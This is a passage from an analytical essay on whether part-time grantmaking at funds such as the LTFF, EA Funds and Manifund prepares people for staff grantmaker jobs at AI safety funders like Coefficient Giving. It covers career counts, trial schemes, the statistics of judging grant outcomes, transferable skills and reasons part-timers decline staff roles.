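Comparing the 24 names with the LTFF and Manifund lists is a better test, and the only match is Bergal. Any undisclosed role would therefore have to be one that these lists do not cover, such as unnamed guest manager, SFF recommender or Future Fund regrantor. A Future Fund role is a real possibility because ten of the 24 joined in 2023 or 2024, soon after the fund collapsed, and someone who had spent a few months giving away its money might well leave that out of an official biography. Each further case would add about four percentage points to the backward rate, so the 8% is best read as a minimum for these 24 people.

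Other funders add at most one case to the count. Lundin, who worked at Astralis, had also led Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support projects that help other charitable work, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Lundin lists that role in his own profile beside a solo consultancy but gives no dates or hours for either, so it is unconfirmed whether he was a part-time grantmaker. If he was one before joining Astralis, adding him would raise the backward rate to three in 25, or 12%. O'Gara does not add a case, because his staff job came first. The count does not cover the rest of Longview's staff or the OpenAI Foundation's, and either funder could have a different pattern.

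### Whether the part-time job made the difference

Neither rate shows whether part-time grantmaking helps anyone get a staff job. A route can be common among staff without having made them more likely to be hired. For example, fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI are fairly common in the group of 24, but the centre picks promising people, and Coefficient Giving might have hired some of them without the fellowship.

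Anyone selected as an LTFF fund manager in early 2021 had also shown good evidence of ability before making grants for the fund. EA Funds invited candidates privately through people it knew and received 66 applications from new candidates across three funds. It tested candidates on evaluating a grant and on ideas for active grantmaking, then checked their references. Candidates could submit existing work instead of taking the tests, and EA Funds gave a previous application to Open Philanthropy as an example, so the two employers were evidently considering some of the same people.

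Part-time grantmaking could still help a career even if the forward rate is low, because the rate leaves out people who turned down staff job offers. If part-time work made offers much more likely but most people preferred their existing jobs, the rate would still be low.

EA Funds' unsuccessful applicants from 2021 would make a useful comparison group. Reviewers graded most of the work samples blind, so it should be possible to compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. If the successful group took program staff jobs more often, that would be decent evidence that the part-time role helped. But the round filled only a handful of places, so one person's career could decide the result.

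## What a funder can learn from someone's part-time grants

Career counts can't show what an employer could learn from watching someone make grants part-time. EA Funds is the only funder known to have set up part-time grantmaking explicitly as a trial. In March 2021 it put newly appointed fund managers on probation for one round, and it took on guest fund managers partly to see who was good at the work.

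### The trial at EA Funds

In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021), Jonas_ and SamDeere announced two-year terms for regular managers. For new regular managers, the March and April round would be a probationary period, in which EA Funds would assess their skills and how they worked with colleagues. The probation hardly mattered at the LTFF, because its three regular managers (Bergal, Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave) were already on the fund. Its newcomers were the three guest managers, Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger.

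Besides training people, EA Funds hoped that guests would bring in different viewpoints, and it could try out promising people who had less experience than its regular managers. The main drawback was the supervision required, since the chair and other staff had to assess and train each guest, and regular managers had to check a guest's recommendations before the fund decided. Donors and applicants would also know less about who was judging applications, because EA Funds didn't plan to keep an up-to-date public list of guests.

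Jonas Vollmer, then executive director of EA Funds, estimated in the comments that a guest would spend about 50 hours on the fund in total, or just over a week of full-time work. EA Funds had just begun offering its fund managers $40 an hour, and at that rate 50 hours would cost $2,000. The supervisors' time may well have cost more.

Probation seems to have worked best at the EA Infrastructure Fund, where Max Daniel was one of the new managers. On 6 July 2021, less than four months after the announcement, Vollmer named him chair. Vollmer praised Daniel's grant evaluations, public communications and thinking about the fund's strategy. He didn't mention how any of Daniel's grants had turned out, which it was much too early to know.

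EA Funds continued the guest scheme after the first round. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *July 2021*, the LTFF's next report, that Hubinger was still evaluating grants in the next round and that Luisa Rodriguez served as a guest in June and July 2021. Including Rodriguez raises the number of known LTFF managers and guests to 19 and lowers the forward rate from 6% to 5%, unless Rodriguez later became program staff.

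Two years later, the LTFF was using guest managers mainly to process applications. Bergal and colleagues reported that by mid-2023 the fund had four permanent managers and five guests, including Eth again. In a question session that Zhang opened that September, a member of the fund's team hoped the new guests would help it reply to applicants faster.

The EA Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund, kept more of the original idea. It advertised for guests to serve three to six months, with a possible permanent place afterwards. It expected them to spend 6 to 20 hours a month on applications, or 18 to 120 hours over the whole trial, plus any time they chose to spend on active grantmaking.

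### What shows within weeks

A supervisor can judge a grantmaker's reasoning as soon as it is written down. In *Long-Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), Gleave explained why he liked topping up doctoral students' low pay. He expected $20,000 a year to buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, or $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, but would lean against paying $200. A reader who disagrees can point to a specific figure, such as the estimate of two to eight hours.

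Hubinger wrote up six grants in the July report, totaling about $341,000. He was most excited about the $150,000 grant for Nick Hay to build simulated environments in which an AI system has to learn to fit in with a group. Hubinger looks for tests that are hard for an interesting reason, and he thought this one was. He called the $100,000 grant towards Aryeh Englander's PhD "quite marginal" and described several ways it could turn out badly. He decided in favor because Englander worked at a large government-affiliated laboratory and needed a PhD to lead an AI safety project there. On another grant, Hubinger said he had deferred to the researcher who would supervise the work.

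From six write-ups like these, a funder can tell whether someone can distinguish a strong case from a weak one and admit to being unsure, but not whether Hubinger was right. The little news about outcomes that had come in by then wasn't very informative. One earlier grantee had left the project Hubinger funded him for, and Dan Hendrycks never took up a $10,000 grant for a competition to build better measures of happiness.

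It is harder to know how much of a published decision was the guest's own, because guests worked "under close supervision" and other managers voted on their recommendations. Ideally, an employer would see the guest's first draft and the score they gave before anyone else commented, but only the fund has those.

A funder can also learn within a few weeks whether someone answers applicants on time. One LTFF manager listed reliability among the three most valuable qualities in a new chair, and ruled themselves out of that full-time job mainly because of their own record of reliability as a part-time grantmaker.

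But a part-timer's lateness is hard to interpret, because someone who takes a month to answer an applicant while running a research group might be prompt with 40 hours a week for grants. Outsiders also can't tell who is responsible. In 2023 an LTFF applicant complained of sending two emails over four months without a reply. The fund apologised for missing the emails, but a prospective employer would learn nothing from this about any particular manager.

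### Why results take years

Linchuan Zhang's first substantial grant investigation for the LTFF led to a $200,000 grant in February 2022 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Zhang felt shaky about the decision at first and later felt really good about it. In June 2023 he wrote that he was still broadly glad Manifold existed but had become more confused about the grant's value, for reasons that had little to do with his judgement of the founders. The team had done about as well as he expected, or somewhat better. But investors now valued start-ups less, and much of the money in effective altruism had disappeared, so $200,000 looked like a bigger sacrifice than it had when he made the grant.

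The LTFF also didn't know how its grants to people studying AI safety had turned out. In 2023 a reader asked what share of the recipients were doing useful work several years later. A member of the fund's team replied that it had nothing public to report, but that its internal checks were encouraging and it was working on a fuller evaluation. They added that the fund had been making large numbers of these grants for only a few years.

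Even with perfect information about outcomes, a funder would need a lot of grants to compare two people. Suppose a strong grantmaker's grants succeed 20% of the time and an ordinary one's 10%. A common standard for such comparisons is 80% power and 5% significance. This means a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a one in twenty chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of grants needed from each person is then

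n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)²

where 0.15 is the average of the two success rates. The answer is about 200 grants each. At 30 grants a year, that takes more than six and a half years. Thirty is a realistic number for a part-timer, since the LTFF's rough figure of 250 grants a year from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people works out at about 29 for someone working seven hours a week.

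The calculation assumes that every grant clearly succeeds or fails independently of the others, that both people choose from equally good applications, and that the funder learns each result immediately. If outcomes take three years to become clear, the comparison takes almost ten years, which is longer than the LTFF existed.

The funder needs fewer grants under other assumptions. If the strong grantmaker succeeds 30% of the time instead of 20%, about 62 grants from each grantmaker are enough. If the funder already knows that ordinary grantmakers succeed 10% of the time, it needs only about 86 grants from the person it is testing.

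An employer choosing between two candidates can also accept weaker evidence than a scientist would. After 30 grants each, the stronger candidate in the original example would have more successes 82% of the time, which would be useful to know when hiring. But six people shared the 27 grants in the LTFF's May 2021 report, so a guest might have handled about five. With five grants each, the stronger candidate would be ahead only 49% of the time, tied 34% of the time and behind 17% of the time. A short trial can therefore test how someone reasons, but it provides hardly any evidence about how well their grants turn out.

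Grantmakers can get feedback sooner by making predictions. Ben Kuhn, a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund in spring 2021, attached an explicit forecast to a grant for the climate charity Giving Green and asked readers for theirs. A commenter on *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) wanted other fund managers to do the same. If a grantmaker made five forecasts about each of 30 grants, such as whether the grantee would hire someone by June, a funder would have 150 forecasts to score within a year or so. This would test whether the grantmaker understands what grantees are likely to do, but not whether the projects were worth doing.

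A second opinion is even quicker to get. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported in *EA Infrastructure Fund* that Daniel's fund asked Vollmer to spot-check its grants from May to August 2021, and that he thought very few were perhaps below the bar. They added that they might raise the bar if few of the grants turned out to be large successes. The spot check showed that two grantmakers agreed, which is useful to an employer who trusts one of them, but both could have been wrong.

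### Who sees the evidence

A committee of Vollmer, Claire Zabel, Nick Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt chose the fund managers in 2021, using work samples, references and interviews. Zabel later supervised both chairs at Open Philanthropy while hearing regularly from the head of EA Funds, and no other funder is known to have seen their work as closely. But committee members stayed out of some decisions because of conflicts of interest, so Zabel may not have seen every candidate's file.

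Bergal had already accepted the Open Philanthropy job by 23 March 2021, when she had chaired the LTFF for less than two months, so her time as chair did not serve as a trial for the job. Her earlier months as an ordinary manager might have helped Open Philanthropy assess her. But if the fund's five managers shared the work evenly, each made only about seven grants in all of 2020, so Open Philanthropy could have read her reasoning on a handful of grants at most.

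Daniel's part-time record is more likely to have mattered, because he had worked on his fund for 20 months before Open Philanthropy hired him. This is an inference from the dates, as Zabel has not said publicly how much the record counted.

The separation in August 2023 closed most of this channel, so the field's largest employer was less likely to notice the LTFF's five guests from that summer than it had been to notice Bergal and Daniel.

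Other funders mostly have to rely on what the funds publish, and those records became less complete. The LTFF made public reports optional for grantees in 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. The Infrastructure Fund cut the detail in its reports because writing them took time away from making grants. A part-timer with five hours a week has to choose between making more grants and better documenting past ones.

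Rejections leave even less of a public record. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the LTFF recommended funding for 159 of 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024. Some of the reasoning behind those 159 is public, but almost none is for the other 666, so a funder usually can't tell from the public record whether someone turned down several excellent projects.

Lightcone Commons may give part-time grantmakers a bigger audience, because its donors have to decide how far to trust each evaluator. The donors expected in the first round included Jaan Tallinn and Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. It is unconfirmed whether Coefficient Giving's hiring managers see the rankings or would use them.

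### Evidence from other jobs

Psychologists have studied how well different tests predict performance in ordinary jobs. A test's validity is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, so 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compared 19 methods using 85 years of research. Work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, had the highest validity at .54. Combining a work sample with a test of general mental ability raised this to .63.

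Job tryouts, in which the employer takes people on and watches them work, did worse than ability tests and cost much more, according to a Portland State University outline of the paper *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psych*. Work samples require candidates to already know how to do the job, which is awkward for a scheme like EA Funds' that was meant partly for people who were still learning.

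Later research was less favourable to work samples. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) found a validity of .26, or .33 after correcting for the unreliability of performance ratings. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues published a large reanalysis of the evidence on many selection methods. They ranked structured interviews first, as Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection* explains, and suggested that earlier researchers had overestimated the validity of ability tests.

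If test scores and job performance both follow a normal curve, a candidate who scores in the top half on a test with a validity of .54 has a 68% chance of being in the top half on the job. With a validity of .33, the chance is 61%, not much better than a coin toss.

A stint as a guest manager falls somewhere between a work sample and a tryout. Guests went through nearly the same selection process as regular managers, including work tests, so a funder could learn from the stint only what the tests hadn't already shown. Fifty hours of real work could show how someone deals with colleagues and deadlines, which a short test can't.

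However, the real work was not standardised. Criteria Corp, which sells hiring tests, says the best methods in both the 1998 and 2022 reviews assess a job's skills directly and in a structured, consistent way. Part-time grantmaking tests those skills directly, but one guest might get six easy applications and another six hard ones.

A funder could correct for this by giving every guest the same few old applications to judge, including some whose outcomes it already knows. Using known outcomes would also shorten the wait for results. But anyone familiar with AI safety would recognise the famous successes, so the funder would have to use obscure projects or remove identifying details. Removing those details is hard when much of a decision depends on the applicant.

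These studies often measured performance by a supervisor's rating, a limit that matters more for grantmaking than for most jobs. A grantmaker's supervisor has to give the rating before most grants have succeeded or failed, so a test that predicts it may only predict whether the supervisor will like the person's reasoning.

The LTFF didn't rely on part-time records when it looked for a full-time chair in 2023. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* describes a three-month trial, after which the fund planned to make a permanent offer only if the person had done at least as well as expected. The trial amounts to about 500 hours of full-time work, ten times what a guest spent on the fund.

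### Microgrants as a first stage

In May 2026 a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* proposed a longer trial with several stages. People would start by making very small grants, like the Rapid Grants from the training organisation BlueDot, or by doing part-time work like the SFF's. A funder would evaluate how they did and gradually give the best of them larger budgets. Coefficient Giving could run such a programme itself and present it openly as a route to a staff job. It could also send applicants who narrowly missed a job to places where they could practise.

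The commenter thought the high bar for staff jobs discouraged good people from applying, since applying takes a lot of effort and the odds look poor. A gradual route would require less effort from them and give Coefficient Giving better evidence. This fits Luke Muehlhauser's account, in which the funder has to judge candidates "with limited investment by both us and the candidate". Microgrants would increase that investment, and Coefficient Giving would own the records, so it wouldn't have to depend on another fund's private notes.

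Supervision is the obvious difficulty. Guests at EA Funds needed a lot of it, and Coefficient Giving's managers are already short of time. Suppose Coefficient Giving tried out 30 people, about 2% of its 1,500 applicants, and each took ten hours of a staff member's time. That is 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks. If the staff member would otherwise direct $30 million a year, the low end of Muehlhauser's estimate for a new grantmaker, the trial would delay about $4.5 million in grants. It would be worthwhile if it had a better than 15% chance of finding one good grantmaker whom the normal process would miss.

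The figure of ten hours of supervision each is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 50 hours each, the required chance rises to about 75%. Managers' time may also be worth more than a new grantmaker's. On these figures, a small pilot looks more reasonable than a programme open to hundreds of people, which doesn't look justified.

Small grants wouldn't do much to solve the problem of judging results. Two hundred grants of $5,000 would cost $1 million per grantmaker, which Coefficient Giving could easily afford for a few promising people. But someone working five hours a week has only about 250 hours a year, or 75 minutes per grant. To make enough grants for a comparison within a year, they would have to decide each one so quickly that the work would hardly resemble the staff job. Microgrants may at least show results sooner than a grant that pays a researcher's salary for a year,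 because the projects are shorter.

Tying bigger budgets to early successes could also reward the wrong choices, because it gives ambitious part-time grantmakers a reason to fund safe projects that finish quickly. The Transformative AI Fund aims for the opposite, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes its funding as tolerant of failure. A funder could avoid this problem by basing the first promotions on written reasoning, forecasts and how people treat applicants, and considering results only once there are enough to judge by.

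Coefficient Giving already does something similar with its junior hires, at much greater expense. Muehlhauser praises four of them for the money they moved and their part in the team's strategy during their first 18 months. He doesn't mention how their grants turned out, which he could hardly have known by then. A funder running a microgrant programme would have to judge people on the same kind of evidence, but could do so before they left their other jobs.

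## Which skills carry over to a staff job

The value of a part-time record also depends on how closely the work resembles the staff job. Part-time grantmakers get plenty of practice judging and rejecting applications. They get less practice writing for people who don't know the field, and very little finding founders, advising large grantees or setting strategy, unless they chair a fund.

### Judging, recommending and refusing

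A grantmaker has to judge a plan and the people who would carry it out. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, treats the two judgments as different skills, because knowing the subject helps much more with judging plans than with judging people.

Part-timers can use the same methods as staff. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin of the governance team describes asking early which piece of evidence would be most likely to change a grant decision. If a proposal looks weak but Levin doesn't know the area, a fifteen-minute call with the right expert may settle the question. Someone with only five hours a week needs this habit even more than Levin.

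But staff often have to judge whole organisations too. An average LTFF grant would support one person for a while, whereas a staff member may also have to decide whether an organisation has a sound board and could manage twice as many employees. Not everyone on staff needs to be good at this. Jake Mendel writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that on large grants he often works with a generalist colleague, who considers questions like the health of the board while he focuses on the research.

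A part-time grantmaker may have learned to judge people through other work. According to 80,000 Hours, one of the best signs of this skill is having hired people who went on to do very well. Someone who runs a research organisation and makes grants on the side has probably learned more about judging people from hiring than from grantmaking, and would bring that skill to a staff job even without the grantmaking experience.

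LTFF managers also refused most of their applicants. Hazell found refusals hardest when the real reason was a lack of staff time rather than a weak proposal, a situation part-timers at an overloaded fund know well. Part-timers are less likely to have refused an organisation they had already supported for years. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantmakers who tried to tell a grantee that things were going badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the funding ended. Giving a clear warning months in advance is a separate skill, and grantmakers seldom need it for a one-off $40,000 grant.

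Skill at writing recommendations carries over only partly. LTFF managers wrote for colleagues who mostly knew the field, and Manifund regrantors have no committee to convince. But a staff member has to explain their reasoning clearly enough for a busy executive to approve a large sum. Levin spent two hours of a typical Tuesday finishing one of these write-ups. Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security at Coefficient Giving, spends about a third of the week writing up grants or memos.

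### Surveying the field and finding founders

Bergal gives the most direct testimony that anything carried over. Besides what she learned from the LTFF's open applications, she says her time there led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to decide faster, simplify its grantmaking systems and look into some areas sooner. This is one person's account, and she held both jobs at once, so some of what carried over was probably fresh information rather than skill. The LTFF was often late itself, and she may have learned the value of speed by seeing how delays affected applicants.

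Applications show what people want to do, which may not be what the field lacks. Chaver's first project at Coefficient Giving started instead with a list of the kinds of security research that seemed most necessary for AI to go well. Chaver estimated how many people were working on each, then tried to fill the gaps.

A part-timer could do this too, but slowly. Hazell says about a week of looking into a neglected area can turn up exciting opportunities. At five hours a week, that would take a part-timer two months and leave no time for applications. But part-timers who work in AI safety already know their own part of the field.

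After finding a gap, staff look for somebody to fill it. Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for proposals, pitching research ideas to promising people and steering applicants towards bigger plans. He gives the example of Jason Gross, who asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They started Theorem, which works on mathematically proving that software behaves correctly. They say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

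Mendel told this story while recruiting grantmakers, and Theorem's success in raising money from investors doesn't show how much it has done for AI safety. Still, in this case the job involved much more than accepting or rejecting proposals. A Manifund regrantor with $100,000 could have had the same conversations with Gross but provided only a tenth of the resulting funding.

Active grantmaking can also be small enough for a part-timer. Chris Bakerlee, who makes biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving, asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. The contact suggested someone in Europe with a master's degree and useful expertise. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of support so the person could leave their job and move into biosecurity. That sounds like a few hours' work, and a regrantor with good contacts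 could do it just as well.

### Advising grantees, setting strategy and persuading funders

Staff members get to know large grantees in a way that part-timers rarely do. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer, told 80,000 Hours that a board seat might let someone see inside one organisation, while grantmaking could let them see inside ten. Lawsen has used that knowledge to find people for jobs at grantees, especially board roles. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

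LTFF managers mostly dealt with applicants one at a time, so they had few chances to advise organisations. Some of them did so elsewhere or ran their own organisations, and a founder who has been through a difficult funding round may well give better advice than a career grantmaker.

Most fund managers had little responsibility for strategy either. When EA Funds appointed managers in 2021, it asked only the candidates for chair to write about the fund's strategic outlook. At Coefficient Giving, even junior jobs include strategy. Mendel considers the technical team's strategy underdeveloped and says new grantmakers can help shape it.

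How much a program officer needs to persuade donors depends on the employer. At a pooled fund, the donors have already given their money, but staff at some funders need a donor's approval for each grant. According to 80,000 Hours, those donors typically know less about the field than a colleague would and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. Among part-time roles, Lightcone Commons probably gives the most useful practice in persuading donors, since its evaluators earn nothing unless donors trust their advice.

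### Why short engagements don't end the shortage

The blogger Scott Alexander, a former SFF recommender, challenged Luke Muehlhauser in May 2026 in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He quickly listed five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He couldn't see why Coefficient Giving had to hire more staff before giving out its money if someone hired for a month or two could find $50 million of worthwhile grants that easily.

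There was also a misunderstanding about who Coefficient Giving wanted. In April, Alexander had asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted these jobs. Hazell answered that the scarcest people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, and able to manage others and build teams. Alexander took this as a requirement for grantmakers in general and thought it should be stated openly in the adverts. Hazell and Muehlhauser replied that it wasn't a requirement.

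Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good grantee might still need money, though he didn't discuss the five organisations. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving. Its next project might be worth doing but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for staff to review its renewal. Or outsiders might not have heard about a large grant it had just received. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

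Some of these reasons help Alexander's case. If Coefficient Giving can't recheck a grantee every few months, or if renewals are waiting in a queue, then it lacks time for passive grantmaking, which is what SFF recommenders do. They also handle a lot of money, about $2.9 million per recommender in the 2025 round. If a round takes one or two months of work, that is a rate of $17 million to $34 million a year, not far from the $30 million Muehlhauser expects a new hire to direct. They couldn't keep this up all year, because they would run out of good applications, but a few temporary reviewers might clear a backlog of renewals.

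Alexander's conclusion that the SFF's work must be either easy or harmful still doesn't follow. The organisations on Alexander's list all already existed. Recommenders could do a decent job on familiar organisations and still be poor at creating new ones, which is a large part of what Muehlhauser wanted new staff for.

Muehlhauser's argument depends on whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, another commenter, called this the key question and wanted much more evidence before considering a job there. In Scher's experience, most efforts to build a field are very hard. Buhl, a commenter who had done some work on starting new organisations, thought it was usually better to found one yourself than to get other people to found a couple.

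Muehlhauser says his team has had "strong success" but gives no figures, and Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. The public evidence is therefore a few successes picked by people who were recruiting. It shows that active grantmaking sometimes works, but not how often or how much staff time it takes. If active grantmaking works less well than Muehlhauser thinks, the skills part-timers already have would be closer to what his team needs.

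Coefficient Giving could benefit more from part-time grantmakers without hiring any. A commenter called Larks suggested that it tell the SFF why it had not fully funded particular applicants. An SFF recommender would then know whether an organisation was still waiting for a review or had been reviewed and judged not good enough.

### The split results of 2021

EA Funds has some evidence that active and passive grantmaking call for different skills. Jonas_ and SamDeere reported that in the 2021 work tests, which covered both, some candidates excelled at one test and scored below average on the other. EA Funds gave slightly more weight to grant evaluation and planned to find other ways to involve the people with the best ideas.

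EA Funds published no scores, and a few split results don't prove much. If scores on the two tests were normally distributed and had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, about 16% of the candidates in the top tenth on one test would still score below average on the other. If all 66 new candidates had taken both tests, about two would have had split results. A single exercise is also a noisy measure, and EA Funds worried that some candidates had had an off day.

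Still, the results are a good reason to test both skills. They also suggest that fund managers are a skewed sample, because EA Funds chose them slightly more for evaluating grants than for thinking of new ones. The LTFF planned to do more active grantmaking from 2021 because it was short of high-quality applications. But applications then surged, which must have left its part-time managers little time to do anything but evaluate them.

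### What employers ask for

Coefficient Giving barely mentions past grantmaking in its job adverts. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advert for its May 2026 round, lists seven general criteria, including good judgement, clear communication and familiarity with catastrophic risks, but not experience of making grants. The closest match is in one of the profiles for US policy specialists, which describes a campaign strategist who has run or funded advocacy on an issue.

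In late 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised for a program officer or senior program officer to work on safety practices at AI companies. It said applicants should expect to spend most of their time planning new projects and finding people to run them, "rather than evaluating inbound proposals". Program officers typically had at least three years of relevant experience in AI safety and governance, and senior ones at least five. The advert listed work at an AI company or a government AI safety institute as an advantage, but not work at a fund.

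Other funders give grantmaking experience more credit. In 2025, Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* asked generalists for "research or grantmaking skills" and listed evaluating grants outside AI as one suitable background. Longview also preferred people willing to advise donors. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, a 2026 advert, asks for at least three years in AI safety, which can include grantmaking. It also lists grantmaking, venture capital or philanthropic experience as a plus, especially if the applicant has helped start organisations or areas of research.

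Part-time years may not count for much under such a rule. Three years at five hours a week is about 750 hours, or less than five months of full-time work. The advert doesn't specify how the foundation would count part-time experience, though many part-timers would qualify through their main jobs anyway.

Coefficient Giving may still consider grantmaking experience, even without a line about it, and part-time work could help someone do better in the selection process. According to the rejection email from the 2026 round, strong candidates stood out partly through their proposals for new projects, which showed "genuine strategic grantmaking instincts", and partly through a short written assignment that tested reasoning under uncertainty. A former fund manager should be well prepared for the assignment, but less so for the proposals. Longview gave its finalists a trial of two to five days on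 top of a paid task. An employer that does this can see how someone works, so it has less need of a part-time record.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours lists making grants first among promising backgrounds, alongside investing in start-ups and working at a government funding agency. It also tells beginners that a part-time job can help, especially one evaluating projects or assisting a grantmaker. Its examples are a cost-effectiveness researcher and an executive assistant, which are much easier jobs to get than a seat on a fund. The guide relies heavily on interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's author, so the guide is not fully independent evidence of what employers want.

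### A skill or a path

Ollie Rodriguez argues in *Grantmaking is more like a skill than a path* (2022) that people should become very good generalists in a particular field and make grants later if it seems useful, rather than set out to become grantmakers. In his view, a grantmaker needs an overview of the field, a theory of what has to change, a strong network and enough technical knowledge to spot errors, all of which are easier to gain by working on the problem. He compares becoming a grantmaker to becoming a professor, which makes more sense as a stage in an academic career than as a goal for a student.

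Rodriguez spent about a third of his 18 months at Longview making grants and thinks he was okay at dealing with grantees and managing his time. But he was too inexperienced to assess most of the proposals and moved to an operations role.

The argument favours part-time grantmakers, because their main jobs often give them the knowledge that Rodriguez lacked. It also implies that making grants teaches the less important half of the job. But when hiring, Mendel found that some researchers who looked very strong on paper had disqualifying weaknesses as grantmakers. Knowledge of the field is therefore not enough, and a part-time stint might have revealed those weaknesses earlier.

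Muehlhauser hired early-career people for the governance team, so Rodriguez went too far in predicting that nearly everyone who could be a strong AI safety grantmaker would already be a leading researcher. The prediction fits technical grants better, since the technical team looks for people who could succeed in research. After reading a draft, 80,000 Hours changed its advice to put more emphasis on becoming skilled in an area first. It kept the word "path" because people can do the job for many years.

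### Training programs

There are few places to learn grantmaking. In 2022, Training for Good planned to pilot an eight-week course, at about five hours a week, for 5 to 10 people with experience in a relevant field. Cillian Crosson, who was designing it, had spoken to about 20 grantmakers and found they broadly agreed with Rodriguez. 80,000 Hours lists two current options: Ambitious Impact's Impactful Philanthropy program and Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which has included projects linked to grantmaking. In July 2026, BlueDot was still developing a course on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking, and Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, described recruiting grantmakers to help write it.

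The closest match to the staff job is a fellowship with Coefficient Giving's technical team, which MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes as junior grantmaking. Fellows investigate grants with a mentor, assess ideas for new organisations, pitch neglected work to possible grantees and may draft part of a call for proposals. They get about as much freedom as new staff. The fellowship covers most of what part-time grantmaking leaves out, and Coefficient Giving's staff see the fellows' work directly.

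A fellowship also takes much more time than guest grantmaking. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS, the first with a track for founding organisations and building up the field, ran for ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month. Ten full-time weeks are about 400 hours, eight times the 50 hours EA Funds expected of a guest manager in 2021. A guest manager could fit that work around another job, but most people would have to leave or interrupt their job to take the fellowship.

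## Why many part-time grantmakers do not want the full-time job

Many people take part-time grantmaking roles so that they can keep their main work, so even those with the right skills may not want a staff job. The forward rate doesn't count people who turn down staff jobs, so the best evidence on willingness comes from people who have tried to recruit or retain grantmakers.

### Why managers left the LTFF

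When Bergal announced she was stepping down as chair, she wrote that fund managers had generally left because they wanted to prioritise their other work. Five regular managers had left since she joined in June 2020: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Adam Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan. She gave much the same reason for the fund's trouble finding new managers, especially people who knew technical alignment.

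Bergal partly agreed with the people who said no. She wasn't convinced that people doing good research or running good organisations should also take on fund work, and she thought her doubts had made her worse at persuading them. Others on the fund disagreed with her, so a more enthusiastic chair might have recruited more people.

Leaving a role of a few hours a week doesn't show that someone would refuse a full-time one. There is no public record of any of the five turning down a staff job, and some may have disliked juggling two jobs more than grantmaking itself. But someone who gives up five hours a week of grantmaking to protect their research seems unlikely to give up that research for a full-time grantmaking job.

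Kagan had different reasons. She left because she lacked time, and didn't return because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. She thought full-time managers and more support would help, and that the fund should be more willing to hire people with more time and less expertise. She didn't say whether she would have wanted such a job herself.

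By August 2026 the remaining managers also had other opportunities. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh writes that these often fitted well with the fund's grantmaking but felt more impactful than making grants directly. He gives the example of Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, so at least one manager preferred building a system for other grantmakers to doing more grantmaking himself.

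### Researchers who would make grants but not leave research

Some candidates turn down job offers from Coefficient Giving. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when a strong candidate does this, the result is often one fewer grantmaker, but he doesn't say how often this happens. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel says he thinks the technical team loses most of its potential candidates well before the offer stage, because it wants people who could succeed in research and most of them don't want to leave research. People who know the field well are also mostly settled in their jobs and unlikely to apply.

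After three calls with Coefficient Giving, a commenter on Mendel's post sent it a list of about ten people who would make good grantmakers and contacted the people on the list. Many of them didn't want to give up research or their other roles entirely, but would be interested in a regranting program. The commenter is probably plex, a LessWrong user whose *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* had criticised Coefficient Giving and most of the other funders.

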